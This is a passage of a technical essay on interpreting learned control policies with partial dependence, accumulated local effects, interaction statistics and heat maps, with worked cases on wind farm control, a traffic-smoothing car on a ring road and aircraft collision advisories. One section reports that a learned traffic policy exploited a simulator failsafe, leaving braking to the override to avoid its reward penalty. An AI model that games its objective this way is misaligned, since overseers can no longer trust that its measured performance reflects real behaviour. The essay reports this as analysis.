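2. For each observation, run the policy with x₁ at the upper end of its interval and again at the lower end, leaving the other inputs as recorded. Subtract the second output from the first.
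3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

The table compares the three methods on the sensor example. It gives the change in each curve from its value at x₁ = 0.

| Method | At x₁ = 0.5 | At x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −2 | +1 |
| Average over observations with that x₁ | +1 | +2 |
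| Accumulated local effects | +0.5 | +1 |

The partial dependence dips in the middle, as if the car braked least at medium speed. This dip comes entirely from averaging over inputs where the two sensors disagree, which never happens in practice. The average over real observations correctly shows how braking grows with the car's speed, but half of that growth comes from the other sensor. Accumulated local effects recover the contribution of x₁ alone.

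Apley tested this with 200 data points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. A decision tree fitted to them extrapolated badly into the empty corners, and its partial dependence was far too high at low x₁. Apley then fitted small neural networks to 50 noisy data sets of the same kind. The accumulated local effects were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. With 50 values per axis, partial dependence also takes 25 times as many evaluations as accumulated local effects for one input, and 625 times as many for two.

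Accumulated local effects don't reveal interactions that cancel out, though. For π = x₁·x₃ above, half the observations have a local slope of +1 and half have −1, so their curve is flat too. If both inputs instead follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, the average local slope at x₁ is ρx₁, and the curve becomes a parabola, ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, while the partial dependence stays flat. (Apley omits the division by 2, but the integral of ρx₁ is ρx₁²/2.) Apley thinks it makes little difference which curve is better, because neither should be read on its own when the interaction is this strong.

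The method also has a version for two inputs, which divides the plane into cells and compares the effect of crossing each cell from left to right along its top edge with the effect along its bottom edge. It then subtracts the one-input effects, so the heat map shows only the interaction and not the action. In Apley's example, a model of who earned more than $50,000 a year, the interaction map falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week goes from 35 to 80 hours. The model's output rises by about 0.6 once the effect of hours alone is added back, so anyone who read the map as the output would get the direction wrong.

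Accumulated local effects are also weak in cells without observations, because the method has no local changes to average there. More generally, they describe the policy near the states it visits. To see how the car brakes when a sensor fails, a reader needs a slice with x₂ stuck at one value, where the term 10(x₁ − x₂)² matters a great deal.

### Testing whether two-input pictures are enough

Two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Friedman and Popescu turned this into a number, the H-statistic. If inputs j and k don't interact, their joint partial dependence is just the sum of the two separate ones. H² measures how far this fails:

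H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ²

The sums run over the recorded observations, after each F is shifted to have a mean of zero. The controller with the wind input has H² = 0 for every pair of inputs. For π = x₁·x₃, with x₁ spread evenly around zero, both separate functions are constant, so H² = 1.

A policy can have interactions even when the pairwise statistic is small for every pair. For example, let π = x₁·x₂·x₃, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The partial dependence on any pair is zero everywhere, so the pairwise statistic becomes 0/0. Two other statistics from Friedman and Popescu detect this interaction, and both equal 1 here. One compares the policy's output with the sum of the partial dependence on one input and the partial dependence on all the others together. The other measures how much of the joint partial dependence on three inputs remains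 after accounting for pairs and single inputs. Testing each input against all the rest is therefore a sensible first step.

A large H² doesn't mean that an interaction has a large effect on the action, because the denominator includes only the variation due to that pair. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole output instead to find influential interactions. Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. For the two speed sensors, H² is about 6.7, although it should be a fraction. On the visited states the policy is almost exactly 2x₁, a straight line, but both partial dependence functions contain the false dip.

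A variance decomposition, which statisticians call functional ANOVA, answers the question about pictures more directly. It writes the policy as

π = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

where f₀ is the average output and each further term depends on one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on. If the inputs are independent, and each term averages to zero over each of its own inputs, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. The share belonging to one-input and two-input terms is then the share that two-input pictures can show. For π = x₁ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₂·x₃ with the same random signs, each of the three terms has a variance of 1, so the pictures account for two thirds of the variation. With dependent inputs the split is no longer so clear. Apley gives the example of x₁ + x₂ with correlated inputs, where a decomposition that insists on uncorrelated terms can't return x₁ and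 x₂ as the two parts.

The result also depends on which output one tests. The toy controller's formula has no interaction, but its clipped force does, because once the force is at its limit a change in x may have no effect. For a policy that picks the highest score, one can test the scores, but even scores without interactions don't produce a fixed region map. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which estimates a policy's performance from recorded data, assumes scores of the form

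Q(x, a) = αₐ + Σₖ qₖ,ₐ(xₖ)

One curve per input and action describes these scores completely. But the border between two actions on a map of x₁ and x₂ lies where their scores are equal, so changing x₃ can move the border by raising one score more than the other.

### Policies built as sums of small terms

Designers can avoid the problem by building a policy only from terms that fit in a picture:

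π(o) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(oᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(oᵢ, oⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve and each fᵢⱼ a heat map. To find the action, a reader looks up one value in each picture and adds them all to the constant β₀, so the pictures together are the whole policy. *BAM* (2026) points out that pair functions can still have complicated shapes that make the model hard to interpret intuitively. It therefore restricts each pair function to an ellipse.

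In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) built a policy with five inputs for a Belgian offshore wind farm. A wind farm sells its power in advance, and for each quarter-hour it pays or receives money depending on how its deviation from the schedule affected the grid's balance. The price is known only afterwards. The policy's inputs are the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation in the current quarter-hour, the estimated error of the farm's own power forecast, and the minute. Its action is how far to raise or lower the farm's output relative to the schedule.

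They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, then fitted sums of small terms to its actions. The full version has five curves and ten heat maps, one for each pair of inputs. An expert version has one curve and six heat maps, chosen so that a specialist could justify each effect to the grid operator. A variant of the expert version gives more weight to actions worth more money. They ran all of these in a simulation with data from the last six months of 2023. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the network's actions that the fitted policy reproduces, and the cost is in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

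| Policy | Pictures | R² | Average cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price thresholds, common in industry | – | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Expert version | 7 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Expert version, weighted by value | 7 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Full version | 15 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural network | – | – | 0.21 | 93% |

The fifteen pictures show the full version completely, but they leave out 39% of the variation in the network's actions. Interactions of three or more inputs probably account for only part of this, since a model that could use any interaction still reached only 0.72. Randomness is another possible cause, because the training method produces a policy that draws its actions at random. If the recorded actions included those draws, no fixed function of the inputs could match them all. The fitted policies still save most of the money, so some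 of the missing variation evidently has little effect on costs.

Some of the individual pictures were surprising. On the price curve, both the policy and the network cut output more sharply between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than at prices further below zero. Bruninx and colleagues found that the final price was more likely to end up negative in this range, possibly because competitors with price thresholds hadn't reacted yet. In the heat map of forecast imbalance against the minute, the column for the second minute looks different from the rest. That is the last minute in which the published price still refers to the previous quarter-hour, so the policy may have learned to rely on the forecast there.

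An effect that is easy to see can also be undesirable. In the full version, a positive accumulated deviation raised the farm's output further. This makes sense if the deviation was deliberate, but if it came from a forecast error, the farm would keep drifting regardless of what the grid needed. The expert version replaced this curve with a heat map that includes the forecast error.

Other recent work uses even simpler sums. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) divides the movement of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, into phases and fits a separate sum of one-input curves to the policy in each. An input can then have different effects in different phases without any heat maps. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains the readable policy directly, so no second model is needed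 to approximate it. It cites a theorem that any continuous function can be built from one-input functions, but this requires two layers, with the second applied to sums from the first. The policy has only one layer, so each output is a sum of one curve per input. This makes the policy easy to draw but unable to represent interactions between inputs within each output.

### Two features out of 3,136

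Freinberger, Lemmel and colleagues (2024), in *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games*, drew slices of a policy with far too many inputs for a grid. The policy plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network scores three actions, which are moving left, moving right and doing nothing. Its first layers turn a stack of four screen images into 3,136 numbers, called features. To draw a slice, they removed these layers and fed features directly into the rest of the network. They picked two features at random, varied them over the range seen in one game, and held the other 3,134 at their averages from that game.

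One study compared an ordinary network with one that contains a simulated quantum circuit. The ordinary network's score surfaces consist of nearly flat facets, while the quantum one's are wavy. This is good evidence about the kind of function each network computes, especially since it agrees with the mathematics. The circuit's outputs are sums of sine waves, and the ordinary network is made of approximately linear pieces.

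The wavy surfaces also cross each other more often. Freinberger and colleagues suspect that this makes the network more likely to give a poor action a high score, so they multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100 to separate the scores. The quantum network's average game score rose from about 84 to nearly 120, while the ordinary network did worse with the same changes. But the researchers also raised the last layer's learning rate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the ideal scores by ten and leaves their crossings in the same places, so if larger rewards helped, they probably did so by changing how the network learned.

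We can learn very little from the slices about how either network plays Breakout. They show one pair of features out of 4,915,680, and nobody knows what those two features respond to in the image. Holding the other features at their averages is also a problem. A feature that responds to the ball in one spot is inactive in most images, so its average is a small positive number. Holding thousands of features at such averages is a bit like showing the network a faint ball in many places at once. A crossing in this slice may therefore not occur in any real game, and a crossing between the two lowest scores wouldn't change the action even if it did occur.

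A better place to cut the network would be one layer later, where it compresses the 3,136 features into 16 numbers. These form only 120 pairs, and they carry all the information about the image that reaches the later layers. One could vary one pair, fix the other 14 numbers at their values from a real moment in a game, and compare the resulting slice with the screen image from that moment.

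## A worked reading: a car that removes traffic jams

A slice is easiest to interpret when it holds few quantities fixed. One learned driving policy depends on only three quantities, so a plot over two of them leaves just one to fix.

The policy deals with jams that have no visible cause. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and several cars back somebody has to stop. Cars join the jam at the rear and leave it at the front, so it travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. Sugiyama and colleagues produced such waves with 22 people driving around a 230 m circular track, without lane changes or traffic lights. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) simulated a similar track with a neural network driving one of the 22 cars, and the waves practically disappeared.

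### The simulated ring

Each car is 5 m long. The other 21 cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic researchers use to imitate human drivers, with random noise added to the acceleration. The network receives three numbers: the speed of the car it controls, the speed of the car ahead (the leader) minus that speed, and the headway, or distance to the leader. It returns an acceleration.

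The full state of the ring is 44 numbers, a position and a speed for every car. Training took about 6 hours with the three inputs and about 24 with the full state. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer weights may need less data, but they didn't test this.

The network has two hidden layers of three units each:

a = w · tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁o + b₁) + b₂) + c

Here o contains the three inputs, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. The first two layers each have 3 × 3 weights and 3 constants, and the output has 3 weights and 1 constant, which makes 28 numbers in total. During training the car sampled its acceleration from a normal distribution centered on a, but in the tests it used a itself.

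The reward at each step was

r = (average speed of all 22 cars) − 0.1|a|

Accelerating or braking at 1 m/s² therefore carries the same penalty as slowing the whole ring by 0.1 m/s. The formula has no term for waves or headway.

Each run lasted 300 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. For the first 75 seconds the IDM drove the learned car too, which gave the waves time to form. The track length varied randomly between runs, from 230 to 270 m (a table in the paper gives 220 m as the lower limit), so the network trained on different traffic densities. Training used six million steps.

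### How it compared with other controllers

The researchers measured average speed over the last 100 seconds of each run, with ten runs at each density, and compared it with two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the speed of uniform flow, in which every car keeps the same constant speed and spacing. Simulated human drivers can't maintain uniform flow because small disturbances grow. The lower benchmark is the average speed with stop-and-go waves. Both benchmarks assume 22 human drivers, so they are only approximate limits for a ring that includes a learned car.

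| Controller | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | none | close to uniform flow at every density |
| Recurrent network | five memory units | close to uniform flow at every density |
| Linear formula, learned | none | good, but below both networks |
| PI with saturation, hand-designed | average of its own past speeds | good in lighter traffic, near the lower benchmark in the densest |
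| FollowerStopper, hand-designed | none | removes waves only up to the density it was tuned for |

The test tracks ranged from 210 to 290 m, so the two networks also did well at densities outside their training range. The recurrent network reached uniform flow sooner on the 260 m track, but its memory made little difference to the final speed.

Both hand-designed controllers come from *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), which tested them with real cars on a ring. FollowerStopper drives at an externally supplied desired speed unless the car ahead is too close. On the 260 m track, it held traffic at 4.15 m/s, about 14% slower than the uniform-flow speed of 4.82 m/s.

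The 14% partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. They chose 4.15 m/s because it was the highest fixed setting that removed the waves on that track. Higher settings often failed, even well below 4.82 m/s. Someone who adjusted the setting for each density would get better results in lighter traffic. The learned network has the advantage of not needing this adjustment, but the comparison doesn't show how well the hand-designed controllers could do with careful tuning.

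In the journal version, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) report a headline improvement of up to 57% over human driving. This matches the preprint's result for a figure-eight road with an intersection, where the program controlled one of the 14 cars. The network in that experiment had hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units and received the positions and speeds of all the cars, so its policy would be much harder to draw.

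### Reading the heat map

Wu and colleagues drew three heat maps side by side, for the small network, the linear formula and the IDM. The horizontal axis is headway and the vertical axis is the car's own speed, both over ranges typical of training. Colour shows acceleration, on the same scale in all three maps. The leader's speed is fixed at 4.2 m/s, a typical speed on the 250 m track.

At a speed of 4.2 m/s and a headway of 12 m, the network's plot has an entry of 0.0, which means the network neither accelerates nor brakes. The car is then moving at the same speed as its leader, so the headway also stays the same. The car can stay at this point as long as the leader continues at 4.2 m/s.

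The network generally accelerates the car below 4.2 m/s, the leader's speed, and slows it above that, except at large headways, where it accelerates the car even above 4.2 m/s. The border between accelerating and braking therefore rises to higher speeds when the leader is far away. The toy controller has a similar border, since it lets the mass approach faster when the target is farther away.

The researchers conclude that the network regulates its speed and headway to match the leader at about 12 m, which is a reasonable description of this slice. The linear formula responds much more weakly, with accelerations close to zero at all speeds and headways, while the IDM responds most strongly. The shared colour scale allows this comparison but shows the linear formula's small slopes in only a few colours.

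Fixing the leader's speed at 4.2 m/s limits what we can learn about jams, because that is roughly the speed of traffic on the ring after the waves have gone. The network removes a wave through its responses while the wave is still passing, when the leader may be stopped or pulling away. Slices with the leader at 0, 2 and 6 m/s would show those responses. Since the policy has only three inputs, half a dozen slices would cover it fairly well.

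### One axis that changes two inputs

Moving along the vertical axis changes two of the network's inputs, the car's speed v and the relative speed, which is the leader's speed minus v. If the leader stays at 4.2 m/s and v rises from 4.2 to 5.2 m/s, the first input increases by 1 m/s and the second falls from 0 to −1 m/s, before the program divides both by the speed limit. A vertical line in the heat map is therefore a diagonal line through the network's inputs, and the change in colour along it combines the effects of both.

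Two invented controllers show why this matters:

A: a = −0.5(v − 4.2)

B: a = 0.5(v_leader − v)

Controller A adjusts the car's speed towards a fixed value regardless of the leader, while Controller B matches the leader's speed. Their heat maps are identical when the leader is travelling at 4.2 m/s.

| Own speed | Leader's speed | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
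| 6 | 6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4.2 | 2 | 0 | −1.1 |

In the last row the leader has braked to 2 m/s. Controller B slows down, while A carries on at 4.2 m/s and will eventually hit the leader unless something else intervenes. We can't tell from the published slice how closely the learned network resembles either controller. Wu and colleagues describe the network as slowing down "when it is faster" than its leader, but slowing down when it is faster than 4.2 m/s would look the same in that slice.

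A second slice at another leader speed would separate the two. If the border moves up when the leader is faster, the network's output depends on the leader's speed. The vertical axis could also show relative speed, with the car's own speed held fixed, so that only one of the two speed inputs changes.

### Which distance is 12 m?

The horizontal axis also needs checking, because *Flow* uses "headway" for two different distances. The network's headway input is the difference between the two cars' positions, which includes the length of one car, whereas headway in the IDM is the bumper-to-bumper gap.

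On a 250 m track with 22 cars, the average difference in position between consecutive cars is 250/22 = 11.4 m. Subtracting the 5 m length of a car leaves a gap of 6.4 m. Wu and colleagues write that the zero at 12 m corresponds closely to the density of uniform flow, where every car has the same spacing. This fits only if the 12 m is a difference in position, which would make the ring 264 m long. A 12 m gap would put the cars 17 m apart and make the ring 374 m long, far longer than any track in the experiment.

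The published speed for uniform flow confirms that the IDM uses the other distance, the gap between cars. On the 260 m track the gap is 6.8 m, for which the formula gives a steady speed of 4.82 m/s, the published value. Entering the 11.8 m difference in position would give about 9.75 m/s.

The weakness in this argument is that the learned car doesn't have to keep the same spacing as the others. If its spacing is 12 m on the 250 m track, the other 21 cars share 238 m and settle at 4.33 m/s. If its spacing is 17 m, they settle at 4.09 m/s. The leader's speed in the heat map, 4.2 m/s, is about halfway between the two, so the track length alone doesn't show which reading is right when the spacing is uneven. The difference in position is still the better reading because of the definition of the input and the reference to uniform flow, and it makes the learned car's gap at the zero about 7 m.

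This calculation also shows that one car on a ring can gain room by slowing slightly. In uniform flow on the 250 m track, all cars drive at 4.36 m/s. If they slow to 4.2 m/s, each of the 21 human drivers follows slightly closer, and the learned car's spacing grows from 11.4 to 14.8 m. A speed reduction of less than 4% therefore gives it 3.4 m of extra road to absorb the leader's braking. In the published plots of the cars' positions over time, the small network's car does leave the largest openings. Wu and colleagues warn that on a road with several lanes, other drivers might move into such an opening.

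### Comparison with a simulated human driver

The IDM is a formula, so we can calculate its surface rather than estimate it from colours. With the values in *Flow*,

a = 1 − (v/30)⁴ − (H/s)²

H = 2 + max(0, v + vΔv/2.45)

where s is the bumper-to-bumper gap and Δv is the car's own speed minus the leader's. H is the gap the driver wants: 2 m, plus the distance covered in one second, plus an allowance for closing in on the leader. The number 2.45 is 2√(1 × 1.5), from the driver's maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². The table gives the acceleration in m/s² behind a leader at 4.2 m/s. The corresponding differences in position are in brackets.

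| Own speed | Gap 7 m (12 m) | Gap 10 m (15 m) | Gap 12 m (17 m) | Gap 15 m (20 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 4.2 m/s | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 5 m/s | −0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 6 m/s | −2.14 | −0.54 | −0.07 | 0.31 |

At 4.2 m/s with a gap of 7 m, the learned network neither accelerates nor brakes, but the simulated driver speeds up slightly and would keep closing in until the gap was 6.2 m. At 6 m/s, the driver accelerates at 0.31 m/s² when the gap is 15 m and brakes at 0.07 m/s² when it is 12 m, switching from one to the other at about 12.4 m.

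The bottom row also shows how much the definition of headway matters. At a headway of 15 m, the driver accelerates at 0.31 m/s² if headway means the gap, but brakes at 0.54 m/s² if it means the difference in position, because the gap is then only 10 m. The program that draws the three plots must subtract 5 m from the difference in position before it applies the IDM formula, or the plots aren't comparable.

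The sign of Δv can also mislead. Wu and colleagues define relative speed as the leader's speed minus the car's own, and use the same symbol in their formula for H. Taken literally, the formula would make the desired gap shrink as the car closes in on its leader. At 6 m/s the gap would be 3.6 m instead of 12.4 m, so the driver would keep accelerating until just behind the leader's bumper. Their description of the IDM plot is roughly similar, with the car accelerating until its headway is very small even when it is faster than its leader. This fits the printed sign better than the correct one, although "very small" is too vague to prove that the plot contains the error. It would be safer to recalculate the plot before relying on it.

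According to the researchers, this late and strong reaction explains why human drivers cause jams. The heat maps are consistent with that, but the learned network also accelerates towards a slower leader when there is enough room. The two policies differ in how strongly and at what distance they react. The colours don't show whether those differences make a disturbance grow or fade as it passes from car to car; finding that out requires a calculation or a simulation.

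### Failsafes that do part of the driving

The traffic simulator has a failsafe that overrides a car when it gets too close to its leader. The failsafe affects all three learned controllers, most obviously the linear one, whose formula has only three weights and a constant. The linear controller's heat map shows very small accelerations everywhere, so it must leave out the failsafe, which would appear as hard braking at small headways. The heat map therefore shows only part of what the car does on the track.

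Wu and colleagues also trained linear controllers with the failsafe turned off, and these typically crashed often or performed much worse. So the linear controller's good results depend on braking that its formula doesn't provide.

The small network also tended to exploit the failsafe. Training can easily produce this tendency because, once the simulator takes over, the car brakes the same way whatever acceleration the network requests, so learning to brake there has no direct benefit. The reward may even discourage braking. The published formula penalizes the action, and if that means the requested acceleration, a network can avoid the penalty by requesting zero acceleration and leaving the braking to the simulator.

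*Flow* uses a network trained without failsafes for its heat map because it was easier to interpret. This network has to do its own braking, so the plot gives a fuller account of its behaviour. But it is a different network from one trained with the failsafe on, and *Flow* gives no separate performance figures for it. The performance results therefore don't establish that the plotted surface produces near-uniform flow at every density. Running the plotted network on the same tracks would show whether it does.

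The recurrent network has no heat map because it has memory. Its average speed was close to the small network's, but the two may react differently. A ring can reach the same speed whether the car brakes early and gently or waits and brakes harder.

### From the ring to Interstate 24

The same research community went on to build controllers for real highways, mostly with more inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes one exception, an earlier simulation of a highway in California. Each learned car received only its own speed, the leader's speed and the gap. When the policy controlled 10% of cars, it cut average fuel consumption by 25% in heavy congestion. With only three inputs, it could have been plotted on the same kind of heat map as the ring controller.

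*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained for Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It has four hidden layers of 64 units each, and the connections between these layers alone have more than 12,000 weights and constants, compared with 28 in the whole ring network. Besides the two speeds and the gap, its inputs include the car's own speeds over the last half second and target speeds for four points up to 1 km ahead. A central program calculates the target speeds from traffic data.

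The test simulation replayed six recorded highway drives, with 200 simulated cars following. When the network drove 4% of the cars and drivers could change lanes, the distance travelled per gallon rose by 6% to 15%. The largest gain came from the drive with the most pronounced waves, where about 5% less traffic got through. In a version without lane changes, removing the target speeds reduced the gain on that drive only from 20% to 17%. The network therefore seems to get most of its benefit from what it can observe nearby.

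This controller also has a failsafe, but the reward discourages the network from relying on it. The reward function subtracts 0.6 for every step with the gap outside the permitted range, but only 0.02 × 3² = 0.18 for braking at the maximum of 3 m/s². It also penalizes large time gaps, partly because stopping would otherwise be the surest way to save fuel.

An early road test on Interstate 24 used four cars with learned controllers. The largest test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 with 100 Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars drove in the morning rush hour and tested several controllers, some learned and some based on mathematical models, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The learned controller in this test adjusted the cruise control's speed and gap settings instead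 of the car's acceleration. Its inputs included past speeds, requests and accelerations, and it combined two networks, one for low speeds and one for high speeds.

In simulations with 4% learned cars, Jang and colleagues found that this controller raised fuel economy in a stop-and-go wave from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on the version of the central program. The gain was about one mile per gallon at a bottleneck, and there was none in free-flowing traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents evidence that a single car with a hand-designed controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave on the highway during the 100-car test. Because that car didn't use the learned policy, the result doesn't measure how well the policy worked.

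Lichtlé and colleagues plot speeds over time, the paths of all 200 cars and the gap in front of a learned car, but they don't plot their policy as a surface. Jang and colleagues present the acceleration controller in much the same way. Their introduction to reinforcement learning includes a surface plot, but its height is the size of the training updates, not a car's acceleration.

A slice of the Interstate 24 acceleration controller would still be possible. One could set the past speeds equal to the current speed, as in steady driving, and fix the four target speeds at values from a recorded drive. The network also receives the two gaps at which the overrides begin, and these depend on the speeds, so they have to be recalculated at every point of the plot. The lower one is

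6 × [v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_leader]

With both cars at 4.2 m/s, this comes to 9.4 m. If the ring network's zero is at a gap of 7 m, as the check above suggests, the highway controller's failsafe would be braking as hard as it can at that gap.

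## From the surface to behaviour over time: aircraft collision advisories

Behaviour comes from applying the policy repeatedly in an environment. As with the ring-road heat maps, the surface alone can't show the resulting behaviour, so one has to add the environment, in a picture or a calculation.

### Trajectories and phase portraits

The simplest such picture is a trajectory overlay, a line on the heat map that traces the policy's inputs at every step of a run from a chosen starting point. Marks at equal time intervals along the line show how fast the inputs change. The table shows the motion of the toy controller's mass, starting at rest at x = 2.

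| Time (s) | x | v | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | −0.58 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1.02 | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.45 | 0.21 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| 7 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The line crosses the zero-force contour after about 1.6 seconds, and from then on the controller brakes. The mass overshoots the target by about 0.09 and drifts back.

With many runs, the lines blur together, so it is better to count how often the inputs fall into each small square of the plane. These counts form a second heat map, which helps to judge how much an odd patch on the surface matters. A patch that no run enters had no effect on those runs, but even a small patch can matter a great deal if every run passes through it on the way to the target.

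A phase portrait shows the motion from every starting point at once. It has an arrow at each point of the plane, and the arrow gives the direction and speed at which the point moves. For the toy controller,

(dx/dt, dv/dt) = (v, π(x, v))

The arrow at x = 2 and v = 0 is (0, −1), which points straight down. The arrow at x = 0 and v = 1 is (1, −1). Following the arrows from any point traces out a trajectory, and here every trajectory spirals in to x = 0 and v = 0.

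The first number in each arrow comes from the definition of speed. The surface supplies the second, which equals the force only because the mass is one unit and the track has no friction. With a mass of four units, the same surface would produce different arrows and larger overshoots.

A phase portrait also requires the two plotted inputs to be the whole state. They aren't for the ring-road car, because the leader's speed changes too. The same headway and speed can then change in different directions at different times, so trajectories cross.

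### A delay that the surface doesn't show

Suppose the toy controller's force takes effect D seconds late, perhaps because of a slow motor or radio link. The controller is still the same function, so its surface doesn't change. But the mass now receives the force computed for its position and speed D seconds ago.

With a delay of 1.1 seconds, a mass held at rest at x = 2 until its release gets a force of −1 for the first 1.1 seconds. After 2.2 seconds it has passed the target by 0.17 and is moving at a speed of 1.48, more than twice its top speed without the delay. The surface gives a force of 1 for this state, the strongest possible braking. The mass gets only 0.40, the force for its state 1.1 seconds earlier, when x was 1.40 and v was −1.10.

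To find the longest delay at which the mass still settles, we can write its motion as an equation. As long as the force stays within its limits,

x″(t) = −0.5x(t − D) − x′(t − D)

where x′ is the speed and x″ the acceleration. *Partial Pole Placement via Delay Action* (2020) studies this same system with adjustable numbers in place of 0.5 and 1. Trying a solution of the form x = eˢᵗ gives

s² + (s + 0.5)e⁻ˢᴰ = 0

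If the real part of every solution s is negative, the motion dies out. If any solution has a positive real part, the swings grow. Without a delay the solutions are s = −0.5 ± 0.5i, so the mass settles. The threshold is the delay at which a solution first has a real part of zero, s = iω, because the mass then swings for ever with a constant width. Inserting s = iω gives

ω² = (0.5 + iω)e⁻ⁱωᴰ

Both sides must have the same size, so ω⁴ = 0.25 + ω². The only positive solution for ω² is (1 + √2)/2, which makes ω about 1.099 radians per second. Both sides must also have the same angle. The left side is a positive number, so its angle is zero, and on the right the angle of 0.5 + iω has to cancel the angle from the delay:

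ωD = arctan(ω/0.5) = 1.144

D = 1.144/1.099 ≈ 1.04 s

This applies a general rule from the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), which calls the result the delay margin. The delay margin equals the phase margin divided by the frequency ω at which the feedback neither amplifies nor weakens a swing. Here the phase margin is 1.144 radians, or about 66 degrees.

With a delay of 1 second, the swings still halve in width about every 22 seconds. With a delay of 1.1 seconds, they double about every 18 seconds until the limits on the force stop their growth. The final swings reach about 1.1 on either side of the target, according to an approximate calculation. A perfectly accurate heat map of the controller would look the same in both cases.

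The delay also changes which surface works well. For a delay of 1 second, *Partial Pole Placement via Delay Action* gives a force of about −0.079x − 0.461v. This plane is much less steep than the toy controller's, yet the motion decays at about 0.59 per second, compared with 0.03 for the toy controller at the same delay. Someone comparing the two heat maps might well think the flatter one reacts too weakly.

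With a delay, a plot of x against v is no longer a true phase portrait, because the next movement also depends on the last D seconds. Trajectories can therefore cross. If recorded trajectories cross on a plot that is supposed to show the whole state, the axes leave out part of that state.

### A table of advisories and a network that imitates it

Pilots also take time to react. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the systems that warn of an imminent collision and issue advisories, which recommend a manoeuvre. The older system, TCAS, assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), treats the response time as random. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but most research on its neural networks concerns the turns.

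The policy behind ACAS X is a huge table of scores, which its designers computed by dynamic programming. Their model gives the probability of each next situation, including random movements of the other aircraft (the intruder). They attached a large penalty to a near collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computation works backwards in time from the situations where the aircraft meet. At each step, it scores every advisory by averaging over what could happen next, until the table is full. No agent learns by trial, because the model already contains everything the computation needs.

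Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with a table for turns that has 120 million grid points and five scores at each. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, which might have room for about 120 megabytes. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, so the penalties shaped the networks only through the table. The result needed only 2.4 megabytes.

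The policy has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading (both measured relative to the aircraft's own heading), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

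The surrounding program stores the latest advisory and feeds it back to the network a second later, which gives the system one step of memory although the network itself has none. The policy can therefore avoid switching advisories too readily. For example, it can continue a right turn in a situation where it would have advised a left turn if no advisory were already in effect.

### Reading the advisory maps

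Julian and colleagues drew region maps seen from above, with the aircraft at the centre. The colour at each point shows the advisory if the intruder were there. Each map varies the intruder's distance and angle and holds the other five inputs fixed. In maps with more time until vertical separation is lost, the region of strong turns is smaller. When the previous advisory is a weak right turn, right turns cover more of the map, which reduces reversals.

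Other features only make sense with the environment in mind. Katz and colleagues show slices of a simplified vertical policy that can advise climbing, descending or nothing. The slices have a notch just before a collision where the policy gives no advisory. Neither manoeuvre can prevent the collision at that point, and an alert would only add a penalty, though a reader could mistake the notch for a dangerous gap. A second notch appears earlier, when both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude. It is better to wait there until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below.

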